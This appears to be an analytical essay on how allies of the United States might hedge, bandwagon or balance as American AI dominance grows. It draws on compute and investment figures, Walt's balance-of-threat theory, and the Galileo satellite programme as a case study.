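# Hedging, Bandwagoning and Balancing: How Allies Respond to a State Nearing AI Dominance

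## The choice facing allies of a state that may dominate AI

When one state pulls ahead in artificial intelligence (AI), the states that rely on it for protection have to decide how to respond to its growing power. In 2026 the leading state is the United States, whose companies build the most capable AI models. It has promised to defend much of Europe since 1949, and it keeps forces in the Persian Gulf. China is its rival and the only other country able to supply AI on a comparable scale.

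The United States can deter more of its allies' enemies with better AI. But if an ally's hospitals, banks and armed forces come to run on that AI, the United States also gains leverage over the ally, which it could use in a dispute over tariffs as easily as one over defence. The US government has already restricted access to American AI, briefly barring foreigners from two models made by the American company Anthropic in June 2026. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) treats the episode as a reminder that much of the world depends on the US government for frontier access, meaning permission and practical ability to use the most capable models and the chips that run them.

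### What an AI hegemon is

An AI hegemon is a state whose lead in AI lets it set the terms on which others get advanced AI and the power that comes with it. The alternatives to its AI must be clearly worse, and its government must be able to tell its companies whom they may serve. A country whose companies sell most of the world's AI is not a hegemon if customers can switch to an equally good foreign product next month, because neither the companies nor their government can then demand much beyond the price. Both conditions come in degrees, and a state can have strong control over access to the newest models but almost none over access to last year's.

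Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the risk to a customer state as moving from dependence into subordination. Nearly every state is dependent in the sense that it buys what it cannot make. A subordinate state is still formally sovereign, but it has lost practical control over systems that its defence, industry and health care need, which narrows its choices.

A decisive strategic advantage is much stronger than hegemony in this sense. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term for a state that can secure the outcomes it wants across every lever of power, and can do so indefinitely. Such a state could impose its will on all its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. An AI hegemon can have far less power than that. For example, the United States could decide which European ministries may use its best model and still be unable to disarm China.

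Analysts disagree about whether AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage. Those who think it can argue that a small lead may grow into a large one, because better AI helps to build better AI. The leader might then design new weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or run foreign influence campaigns of a quality nobody can match. Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, argued that such a lead could even upset nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest are doubtful, because these capabilities are speculative and the leader would have to meet a set of demanding technical conditions to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept. A rival that can still land a few warheads on American cities can still refuse American demands. It is also uncertain whether superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) is near.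 Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that it could arrive within three to five years if present trends hold, but that this path may not lead to it at all.

An ally can be worried without settling this argument, and a promise of good behaviour from the leader may not reassure it. Patell and Guest give two reasons why such promises are hard to believe. First, a promise made now has to hold in a future where the leader is much stronger and would suffer relatively little from breaking it. Second, intentions change as governments and the people in them change. Patell and Guest have America's adversaries in mind, and the fear they study is of a threat to a country's survival, but neither reason depends on hostility. A friendly government that trusts the present administration completely could have the same doubts about the one after next.

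### Who controls the supply of AI

How close the United States is to AI hegemony depends on what others could use in place of American technology, and this varies along the supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides that chain into 14 layers and 137 inputs, from helium to data-centre capacity. A simpler division has four layers: chips, the data centres that house them, the models developers train there, and the applications that use those models.

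The American company Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but it does not make them. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. European, Japanese and South Korean firms supply much of the equipment and materials, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that they have so few suppliers that those suppliers can cut others off. Many of the chokepoints are in states friendly to the United States rather than in the United States itself. The United States and these states therefore depend on each other, though not equally, because US export rules also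 reach some semiconductor equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings notes.

An ally that wanted to replace its American AI chips with Chinese ones would currently find very few to buy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the output of Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, is less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, measured in computing power. The share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

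Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute here means the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. Of all the AI compute delivered since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share seems to be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates, gives 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

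Europe's share of frontier compute is small by any measure. The best available figure is a rough one from a bank's slide. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the European Union less than 5%. Its figures for the United States and China match Epoch AI's May 2025 comparison of large clusters of AI chips, which is a different measure from the count of deliveries.

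| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | part of the remaining 18% |
| Frontier compute, 2025–26 (MUFG) | 75% | 15% | under 5% (EU only) |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Notable AI models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | 2 |

An ally can easily confuse location with ownership. Liu and Turobov record where a supplier has its headquarters separately from where the work takes place. Swiss firms have a part in nine of the 137 inputs, but only one of those activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnam shows the reverse, with one input linked to Vietnamese firms and four to Vietnamese territory. Neither kind of link proves that a government controls anything. A state that persuades an American company to build a data centre in its desert has the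 buildings, the power contracts and some influence over the company, but this does not give it a say over who may use the chips.

**Models.** The strongest models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep them on their own or rented servers and sell access. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Anyone with enough chips can download and run it, and nobody can take it back, so it is the obvious fallback for a government that fears losing access.

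The fallback, open-weight models, is only months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, against 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached 337 only 93 days earlier. The lag for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which matter more than most to a defence ministry.

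All these numbers cover only released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lag behind what the leader actually has may be longer. A lag in days also doesn't measure usefulness. Three months may hardly matter for translating documents but matter a great deal for finding a flaw in a power grid's software before an attacker does. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and the open or cheap ones the frontier premium, and the larger it is, the more a cut-off would hurt. The best protection against dependence on the United States is currently a Chinese model, which is politically awkward. An ally that will accept only an American one falls about another three months behind and still needs chips to run it.

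**Applications** are the least concentrated layer. American firms dominate general-purpose software, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. But China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, Brookings reports, and Japan, South Korea and Europe have manufacturers with long experience and valuable operating data. Many governments outside the two leaders hope that using AI well across the economy will matter as much as inventing it.

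AI investment is distributed in much the same way as compute. American private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times China's. India attracted $4.1 billion and Saudi Arabia $2.0 billion. Stanford HAI warns that such figures leave out government-backed funding, and Chinese state funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The figures probably also understate investment in the Gulf, where state funds do much of the investing. Including state funding would not close the gap with the United States, however, since Brookings expects the five big American firms to invest more than $700 billion of capital in 2026 alone, much of it for AI.

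Companies own nearly all of this. Segal notes that the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment was more than $109 billion in 2024. The United States is a potential hegemon because its government can license or forbid what these firms do, and put pressure on them. Segal adds that the firms could also cut off a weaker state, for instance in a dispute over taxes or content rules, so an ally may depend on the goodwill of the firms as well as that of the US government.

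### Middle powers, allies and partners

Segal describes the AI world as bipolar, with the United States and China far ahead of a group of middle powers: the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. A middle power in AI has enough money, talent, energy or industry to matter in some part of the supply chain, but too little to match the two leaders across all of it. Middle powers may never catch up if models keep needing huge amounts of computing power and AI begins to speed up its own development.

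The term describes what a state can do, not its ties to the United States, which vary considerably. Allies in the strict sense promise by treaty to help one another in war. Most European governments have made such a promise through NATO, whose founding treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all but lets each member judge what help is necessary. Of the European Union's 27 members, all except Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta belong to NATO.

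India and the Gulf states are partners that buy American weapons, train with American forces and in several cases host them. Unlike NATO's members, they have no mutual defence treaty that obliges the United States to fight for them. The US government named India a Major Defense Partner in 2016, which eases its access to American military technology, and gave the United Arab Emirates the same title in 2024. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar are Major Non-NATO Allies, and President Trump announced that status for Saudi Arabia in November 2025. The status brings privileges in arms sales and defence research but no commitment to defend the country that holds it. Under an executive order of October 2025, the United States also regards an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security, but a later president can revoke the order. Oman has none of these titles, though it has let American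 forces use its bases since 1980. All of these states can be called allies in the loose sense that they rely on the United States for security.

An ally that depends on a stronger state for protection has two fears, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Abandonment is the fear that the protector will desert it when it needs help. Entrapment is the fear that the protector will drag it into a conflict it has no interest in. Snyder argued that reducing one fear tends to increase the other. An ally that stays close to its protector to avoid abandonment has less room to stay out of the protector's conflicts. If it keeps its distance instead, the protector has less reason to come to its aid.

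The fears of abandonment and entrapment both apply to AI. The leading state can now abandon an ally in peacetime, without withdrawing troops or changing the treaty, by cutting off the ally's access to frontier AI. Entrapment can mean having to give up Chinese equipment, customers or research partners because of a technology contest that the ally did not start. Neither term quite covers the possibility that the protector will use its lead to extract concessions from the ally itself.

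International relations theory describes three broad options for an ally in this position. It can balance by building up its own strength or joining others to check the leading state. It can bandwagon by siding with the leading state, to avoid harm or to share in the gains. Or it can hedge by keeping the benefits of the relationship while preparing a fallback.

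## Walt's theory that states balance against threats, not power

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the classic argument for resisting a leading state in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which gave balance-of-power theory its modern form. No authority stands above states to protect them, so a weaker state can never be sure how a stronger one will use its strength. The weaker state therefore arms or seeks partners. Waltz wrote that secondary states, if free to choose, "flock to the weaker side", provided their coalition is strong enough to deter an attack. If he is right, allies of the United States should grow warier as the American lead in AI grows, however well the United States behaves.

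Stephen Walt changed one part of Kenneth Waltz's balance-of-power theory. He argued that states balance against the state that threatens them most, and that power is only part of what makes a state threatening. He made this argument first in an article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), and then in a book, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987).

Power alone poorly explains who sided with whom in the twentieth century, as figures in Walt's *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988) show. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia together had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the United States entered the war and Russia left, the Allied share was 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. In 1950 the United States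 produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet Western Europe sought American protection from the Soviet Union.

The world-war figures are weaker evidence than they look because they count only coalitions that had already formed, and a coalition that forms against a strong state will usually outweigh it. The 1950 figures are harder for Waltz to explain, because the United States was far ahead even without allies, and the states that might have balanced against it joined it instead.

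### What makes a state threatening

Walt divides threat into four components:

- Aggregate power is the total of a state's resources, including its people, wealth, industry, technology and armed forces.
- Geographic proximity matters because a state's ability to use force falls with distance. A neighbour is more dangerous than an equally strong state across an ocean.
- Offensive capability is the specific means to attack another state's territory or unsettle its politics, such as mobile long-range forces or an ideology that might catch on among its people.
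- Perceived intentions are what other governments believe the state wants to do with its power.

If any one of the four components of threat rises while the others stay the same, other states should become more likely to seek protection. In his *Book review* of Walt, Stuenkel (2013) treats the attention to perceptions as a criticism of earlier realists, who explained alliances by material strength. This attention to perceptions also makes the theory harder to test, because someone who knows that a state balanced can usually find a reason why it felt threatened. In a chapter of Ikenberry's collection *America Unrivaled* (2002), Walt concedes that nobody has found a valid way to add the four components together.

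Walt expects a threatened state to usually balance rather than bandwagon. A state that waits too long to curb a potential hegemon risks its own survival, and joining the hegemon means, in the words of the 1985 article, "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". It is safer to join partners too weak to dominate their own allies.

### Evidence from the Middle East and southwest Asia

In his 1987 book, Walt tested the theory mainly by studying 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He compared five explanations of why states ally: to balance against a threat, to bandwagon with it, to join states that share their ideology, to gain aid, or because a foreign power steers them from inside through agents, advisers and propaganda (penetration). He found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. Ideology mattered less, and some ideologies divided the states that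 shared them. Neither aid nor penetration was a powerful cause of alignment by itself. If that finding carries over to AI, an American offer of chips will not be enough to secure a loyal ally.

In the 1988 article Walt turned to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Iran's government tried appeasement first. In 1946, with a Soviet-backed breakaway republic in the north, Prime Minister Qavam brought three members of the pro-Soviet Tudeh party into his cabinet. By late September he had concluded that conciliation was failing, and in mid-October the Shah ordered him to expel the Tudeh ministers. The United States did not announce until 28 October that it would sell Iran several million dollars of military equipment. Walt takes this as a sign that weak states will resist a powerful neighbour even without a firm guarantee, although the American ambassador had privately urged resistance.

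India and Pakistan worried more about their neighbours than about either superpower. India belonged to neither Cold War bloc, but it took arms from both superpowers around the time of its 1962 border war with China. It received $92 million worth from the United States between 1962 and 1965, and $130 million worth from the Soviet Union between 1962 and May 1964. Pakistan mainly feared India. It allied with the United States for protection, then drew close to China as well.

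These cases support Walt but only partly resemble the AI case. The threatening state was usually nearby and openly hostile, so several components of threat coincided. The governments Walt studied rarely had to decide how to respond to a friendly protector that was growing much stronger. The political scientist Randall Schweller also argues, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), that Walt looked for bandwagoning only among threatened states and so missed states that join the stronger side for gain.

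Wikisum's *Walt*, a set of graduate students' notes, lists three exceptions that Walt allows. A state may bandwagon if it is much weaker than the threatening state, since its resistance would change little, or if it can find no allies. It may also bandwagon during a war once the outcome looks decided, because it wants to finish on the winning side. Latin American states, for instance, have seldom balanced against the United States. Only Cuba and Nicaragua had clearly done so by the 1980s, and both relied on Soviet help.

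### Why few states balanced the United States after 1991

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States without a serious rival and removed the threat that had made its allies need it. By 2001 the United States produced about a quarter of the world's output and spent as much on defence as the next nine countries combined, six of which were its close allies. According to Waltz's theory, other states should have begun to resist it. He still expected them to, writing that "balances disturbed will one day be restored", but did not claim to know when.

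Walt found some resistance but called it half-hearted. NATO's European members had committed to an independent defence force, and Russia and China had signed a friendship treaty in July 2001. Nobody was seriously trying to build an anti-American alliance, and NATO had gained three members.

In his 2002 chapter, Walt considers each component of threat separately. American power worried other states, but it also deterred them, since any state that led the opposition might attract the full hostility of the United States. Walt therefore argues that balancing increases with the leading state's power up to a point, then declines as resistance begins to look futile.

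Distance helped the United States more clearly. The major powers of Europe and Asia lie close to one another, so each worried most about its neighbours and welcomed a strong friend overseas. "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own," a European diplomat said. Offensive capability counted against the United States. Its air power could reach almost anywhere, and Chinese, Russian and European leaders criticised its plan for a national missile defence, which could weaken their deterrents. But few governments thought the United States wanted their territory, and Walt argues that this made its other strengths easier to tolerate.

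Potential balancers also had trouble acting together. Walt's 2000 working paper, an earlier version of the chapter, draws on the theory of collective goods. A check on American power would benefit every state that wanted one, whether or not it had contributed, so each had a reason to leave the work to others.

Other scholars stress a single cause. William Wohlforth argues that the American lead was too large to challenge. John Ikenberry points to institutions such as NATO, which made it harder for the United States to threaten or abandon its allies. Walt includes both arguments in his own theory, but this makes the theory hard to disprove, because it can attribute the same lack of balancing to overwhelming power, distance or good intentions. The political scientist Christopher Layne is less convinced that American size or benevolence prevents balancing. He cites what he calls a seemingly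 ironclad rule that other great powers end up balancing against hegemons and defeating them.

Historical evidence gives some support to Walt's argument about distance. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) examined coalitions over five centuries. Great powers often combined against a state that threatened to dominate the European continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. At sea, greater concentrations of power led to fewer and smaller opposing coalitions, and states allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking land from other great powers. On that explanation, the result is evidence about the effect of a state's aims as well as its distance.

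In *Alliances in a Unipolar World*, Walt (2008) later considered how different states would act under a single dominant power. He expected no military coalition against the United States unless it began a major effort to expand. Lesser powers would use soft balancing, or checking the leader by diplomatic, legal or economic means. Medium powers might ally with one another to reduce their dependence, and weaker states would ally with the United States to use its power against local enemies. He still expected bandwagoning to be rare.

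Walt has since become more pessimistic about American intentions. *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt 2026) argues that the United States under President Trump seeks the larger share of every deal, with allies as much as with rivals. Some allies appease it for now while they look for other partners, because they cannot rearrange their trade and supply chains quickly. Yet Walt still does not expect a "vast countervailing coalition", since the United States is too strong and too well placed geographically. Good intentions therefore cannot fully explain why states did not balance against the United States after 1991. Its power and its distance from other states, the meaning of which AI changes, must explain much of it.

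### Distance and dependence in AI

Walt's concept of aggregate power applies easily to AI. Compute, models and investment are resources like any other, and the United States leads in all three. But allies could never use an American aircraft carrier for their own purposes, whereas they can rent American models for their tax offices and armies. The same advance in AI can therefore make an ally both stronger and more exposed to American power.

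Offensive capability also still matters when a state's power comes from AI, but outsiders find it harder to see. Walt advised the United States to keep its forces in defensive roles, as in South Korea, because this reassures allies without provoking enemies. Allies could see where the troops were and roughly what they were for. A model that finds flaws in software can help an ally repair its power grid or help someone else break into it, and the ally cannot tell from outside which use the leader intends.

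Of the sources of threat in Walt's theory, proximity is the one AI changes most. During the Second World War the Shah told American officials that the United States was an especially valuable ally because it had "no contiguous frontiers and no selfish ends to serve in Iran". But a model running in Virginia can serve a ministry in Warsaw almost as quickly as an office in Washington, and the American government can have it switched off just as quickly, so the ocean does not protect Poland from losing access.

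Dependence on remote models and chips has partly replaced proximity in determining how exposed a state is to a threat. A cut-off would do great harm to a country whose hospitals, banks and armed forces run on American AI, but very little to one whose officials use it to draft letters. A country can reduce its dependence by keeping an open-weight model in reserve or buying from several suppliers, whereas it cannot move away from its neighbours. Dependence can also be mutual, as it is for states whose firms make chip equipment that American companies need. The damage is also limited, since a supplier can paralyse a ministry by withdrawing a model but cannot occupy a city that way.

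Physical proximity still matters when allies assess threats from states other than the AI leader. Poland will border Russia however AI develops. Zachary Selden found that between 2001 and 2009, when American foreign policy was unpopular abroad, many states strengthened their security ties with the United States, largely because Russia and China were growing stronger nearby. Dependence on a distant leader makes that leader more dangerous to an ally, but it does not make the ally's neighbours less dangerous, so an ally exposed to both may still decide that the neighbour is the greater threat.

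### Can an ally judge the leader's intentions?

Suppose two leading states have identical chips, models and armies, and are equally close to customers who depend on them equally. One publishes its access rules, gives a year's notice of any change, and has never used a cut-off as leverage in an unrelated dispute. The other suspends a customer's access during tariff talks and restores it when the customer gives way. Waltz's theory gives no reason to expect the two sets of customers to behave differently, but Walt's theory implies that the second set should work much harder to build alternatives and find partners. Walt made the same point in 1988, arguing that the more aggressive of two equally powerful states is more likely to drive others into alliance against it.

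The first leader's customers still face some risk, because it could cut them off just as easily. Their confidence is based on its past conduct. Patell and Guest, who also doubt promises of restraint, identify two problems with that kind of evidence.

They call one the power-shift problem. The leader's behaviour today shows how it acts while other states can still constrain it, but is little evidence of what it would do after AI had removed those constraints. Promises that carry a penalty if broken help only if the penalty would outweigh what the leader could gain by exploiting its advantage. Otherwise an aggressive government could behave well until it was strong enough to stop. Public promises work by making it embarrassing to break them, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners, particularly if the voters benefit.

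The type-shift problem is that the leader's aims can change. Patell and Guest suggest that because no official has ever held this much power, adversaries may assume by default that whoever holds it will seek more.

The power-shift problem is less severe for an ally than for the adversaries Patell and Guest have in mind. The United States has been able to coerce Denmark or Bahrain for decades, so its record with them is evidence of how it treats states it has that much power over. China has never been in that position. The United States would also gain less from coercing an ally, which might win it a better trade deal but would not remove a rival for good. So the loss of a base or a large customer might be enough to deter the United States.

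How much a leader's past restraint should reassure its allies depends on why it was restrained. Walt argues that the United States worked through multilateral institutions during the Cold War because it needed its allies' support. If AI makes allies' bases, soldiers or factories less useful, the leader has less reason for restraint, and decades of good treatment become a poorer guide to its future behavior. Allies should therefore consider whether the leader will still need them, as well as how it has treated them.

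The type-shift problem is at least as serious for allies. A rival already plans for a hostile White House, but an ally may have built its public services on the assumption of a friendly one. Walt observes that Trump's second term ended allies' hope that the first would not be repeated. Allies do have more ways than rivals to influence what happens, though they cannot vote in American elections. Ikenberry stresses how open the American political system is to foreign friends, who can follow its debates and lobby inside it.

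One remedy is to remove the harmful option instead of promising not to use it, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The nearest equivalent for an ally would be a copy of a frontier model's weights on servers it controls. A later president could refuse updates but could not easily take the copy back. The copy would lose much of its value as newer models appeared, and the United States would have to accept the risk that the weights would leak.

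Reassurance may also have to go further for an ally than for a rival. Patell and Guest want to keep adversaries from starting a preventive war, a step so desperate that partial reassurance might prevent it. An ally can do something far less drastic, which is to start funding a fallback, at a level of worry that would never lead anyone to war.

### A prediction that could fail

Balance-of-threat theory can explain almost any outcome if the analyst infers how threatened an ally felt from its response. To test the theory fairly, the analyst has to record the ally's dependence on American AI, the danger from its neighbours and the way the United States has treated it before looking at its response. The test can include India and the Gulf states, because Walt defines alliances to include informal commitments to security cooperation as well as treaties (in his chapter of a 2011 volume edited by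 Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth).

Walt's theory implies that an ally will balance against the United States more after American conduct towards it becomes more coercive, but not merely because the American lead has widened. The response should be strongest where the ally depends heavily on the United States and no neighbour poses a greater danger. If a neighbour does, the ally should stay close to the United States, which would count as balancing against the neighbour, not bandwagoning with Washington. Where the danger is unclear, Walt himself expects states to stay neutral or hedge.

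Walt's three exceptions could excuse many failed predictions, since most allies are weak in AI, the only other full supplier is China, and some governments may decide that the race is already over. The fairest test is therefore how states with some capacity of their own and partners to combine with, such as the larger European countries, respond to the United States. If American coercion leads them to move closer to it, with no worse enemy nearby, Walt is wrong about them. If they balance just as hard against a United States that has treated them well, only because its lead has grown, then Waltz was right that states balance against power and Walt didn't need to amend his theory.

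## Ways an ally can balance, and when the lead is too large

An ally that wants to balance against its own protector has to reduce the protector's power over it without driving the protector away, because it still wants the protector's troops, intelligence and weapons. That rules out what a rival could do, such as aiming missiles at the protector or signing a pact against it. Scholars have several overlapping names for the methods that remain.

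*Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) describes two traditional methods, internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, and external balancing, in which it joins other states. In AI, a government balances internally when it pays for its own data centres and models, and externally when it pools chips and money with others to check the leader. Internal balancing can also happen between allies. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, another American ally, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) presents this as a warning about what coercion does to supply chains.

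Hard balancing means building up arms and forming opposing alliances. The political scientist T.V. Paul argues in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005) that states resort to it only when they fear for their sovereignty or survival. Few American allies have feared the United States in this way, so he expects them to use milder methods.

Soft balancing is the best known of these. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, says it aims to delay, frustrate and undermine American policies without directly challenging American military power. Paul describes it as limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the United Nations, whose members might upgrade them to real alliances if the United States went too far. He also includes a limited arms build-up, so his version overlaps with hard balancing. Both think soft balancing could later turn into hard balancing.

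Layne adds leash-slipping, in which a state builds up its military capabilities so that it can run its own foreign policy, even though it does not expect the leading state to attack it. Under Charles de Gaulle, for example, France built its own nuclear weapons and left NATO's military command in 1966, but it stayed in the alliance. Layne distinguishes this from economic prebalancing, in which a state concentrates on closing the economic and technological gap and puts off an arms build-up. He thinks China was doing this in 2006.

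An ally can also try to restrain the leader by moving closer to it. This strategy, called binding, means joining a strong state's institutions to gain some control over what it does. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1976 that European governments had often used alliances to manage their partners as well as to oppose their enemies. In 1821 and 1822, for instance, the Austrian and British foreign ministers helped keep Tsar Alexander I out of a war with the Ottoman Empire by appealing to his commitments to the other great powers. In *Dangerous Alliances* (2004), Patricia Weitsman describes a related practice, tethering, in which a state allies with a potential enemy to keep the danger manageable. The AI equivalent of binding would be a treaty that obliged the United States to consult its allies before it restricted a model. The strong state has to agree to such an arrangement and can usually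 leave it, so binding works best while that state still needs something from the states trying to bind it.

### Galileo under five labels

The European Union's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is a useful test of these labels because Europeans could already use the civilian signal of the American military's Global Positioning System (GPS) for free. Until May 2000 the military deliberately made that signal less accurate than its own, and afterwards it could still deny the signal in a war zone. In March 2002 European governments agreed to develop Galileo, after the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe would otherwise become a technological vassal. China joined as a partner in 2003 and promised €200 million.

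The United States objected most strongly to Galileo's encrypted signal for European governments, which would have overlapped with a new American military signal. American forces could not have jammed Galileo's signal on a battlefield without also jamming their own. In June 2004 the EU agreed to change Galileo's design so that they could. Galileo began its first services in December 2016.

| Label | How it would describe Galileo | Where it fits badly |
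|---|---|---|
| Internal balancing | The EU built satellites of its own so that it would need GPS less | The EU is a union of governments, not one state |
| External balancing | European governments pooled their money and brought in China | None of them promised to act together against the United States |
| Soft balancing | A civilian programme would have weakened American control of navigation in wartime | The EU gave up that effect in 2004 |
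| Leash-slipping | European forces could operate without GPS | Much of the case for Galileo was commercial |
| Binding | The 2004 agreement committed both sides to compatible signals | The United States kept full control of GPS |

Leash-slipping seems to describe Galileo best. When the United States objected, the EU gave up the feature that would have obstructed American forces and kept the one that let Europeans manage without GPS. Whether this counts as internal or external balancing depends mostly on whether one treats the EU as a single actor, so that distinction doesn't help much in understanding what Europeans wanted.

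### Balancing or ordinary bargaining?

A sceptic could say that Galileo was meant to create jobs and sell receivers, and that none of the labels is needed to explain it. Brooks and Wohlforth raise this doubt about soft balancing in general. They argue that other states often hinder the United States, but that this counts as balancing only if those states are responding to the danger of concentrated American power and would not have acted without it. Otherwise the cause may be economic interest, a local security problem, a policy disagreement or an election at home.

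In 2003 the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey, which several scholars called soft balancing. But the Turkish government had asked parliament to approve the plan, and more members voted for it than against. Another 19 abstained, which under the parliament's rules left the plan three votes short, and some members may not have known the rule. Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that Russia would have been just as keen to sell arms to China and India if the United States had cut its defence budget by two-thirds.

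Brooks and Wohlforth's closest case to Galileo is the EU's plan for a rapid reaction force of 60,000 troops. They found that the planners were mainly preparing for abandonment, because they feared the Americans would stay out of the next Balkan war, though European officials sometimes presented the force as a way to gain independence from the United States. The force would have complemented American forces and done little to constrain them. Brooks and Wohlforth put little weight on speeches about a multipolar world, since leaders give up nothing by making them and can win votes. They ask instead how much a government will give up to constrain the United States, and the EU would not give up very much over Galileo's encrypted signal.

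One reply is that the sceptics chose cases from a period when American power threatened few governments. Friedman and Long (2015), in *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, look at Latin America between 1898 and 1936, when the United States frequently sent troops into the region. Latin American states tried to stop these interventions by creating international norms against them. Their effort is much harder to explain as ordinary bargaining, because American power was the problem they were trying to solve. Layne replies that a state can have good reason to offset a hegemon's power even when it doesn't fear an attack.

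Brooks and Wohlforth seem to be right about Iraq, but their distinction between bargaining and soft balancing is harder to apply to AI. They concede that the two look most alike when a state is trying to improve its long-term leverage. The danger an AI hegemon poses to an ally is largely that it will force the ally to accept bad terms. A government that pays for a second supplier to get a better price from the first also makes a cut-off less harmful, even if that wasn't its aim.

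Their counterfactual test is still useful for working out why a government pays for a national model. Would it still pay if the best foreign models came from ten countries of similar strength? If so, it is pursuing industrial policy, or perhaps prestige. If it would happily buy from abroad instead, it is paying to escape American power.

### The argument that balancing stops being worthwhile

So far the question has been what balancing looks like. Wohlforth, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), gave a reason to expect very little of it. Many scholars then believed that other powers would soon rise to match the United States. Wohlforth argued that a world with one superpower was both durable and peaceful, and his reasoning about durability runs roughly as follows:

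1. The United States leads in all the main kinds of power at once, including wealth, technology and military strength. Earlier leading states had usually been strong in some and weak in others.
2. No other state can match it alone for a long time. He wrote of "many decades", in a passage that *Unrest Assured* (2011) quotes.
3. A counterweight would therefore have to be an alliance. But an alliance uses its members' resources less efficiently than a single state uses its own, because the members argue over who pays and who commands, and any of them may leave.
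4. Distance also protects the United States, as Walt pointed out. A state in Europe or Asia that armed itself heavily enough to challenge the United States would frighten its neighbours first, and they would ask the United States for help.
5. Each state therefore expects to pay a great deal for a small chance of success. Above some threshold in the leader's share of power, a counterbalance becomes, in Wohlforth's words, "prohibitively costly", and states do better by dealing with the leader.

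Walt also thought that states would resist less once the leader was strong enough. The argument's main weakness is that nobody has agreed on how strong that is, so any absence of balancing could be taken as proof that the leader had passed the threshold.

*Waiting for Balancing* (Lieber and Alexander, 2005) argues that most countries did not balance because American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups. Wohlforth's explanation is that balancing was beyond their means. The two explanations lead to different predictions only if the leader starts to threaten states that had felt safe. Lieber and Alexander's reasoning implies that those states would then balance, while Wohlforth's implies that most still would not.

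Layne accepts that he and Waltz were wrong to predict quick balancing in the 1990s. One reason he gives is that an existing hegemon is harder to balance against than a rising one, which matters particularly for AI. Governments that expect the lead to become unassailable should therefore act early, even though the evidence that they need to is weakest then.

Brooks (2023) still holds in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that other countries cannot match American power by joining forces. A Cato Institute reply to Brooks and Wohlforth objects that whether states balance is better evidence of the distribution of power than how hard they balance, and that the United States already behaves like a state under pressure from China. The same objection applies in AI, where China is a possible partner for allies of a kind Wohlforth thought was missing in 1999, although it cannot yet supply many chips.

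The first three premises apply fairly well to AI, given the American lead in compute and investment. The fourth applies less well, because an ally's neighbours have little reason to fear its language models, though they may not want to depend on them.

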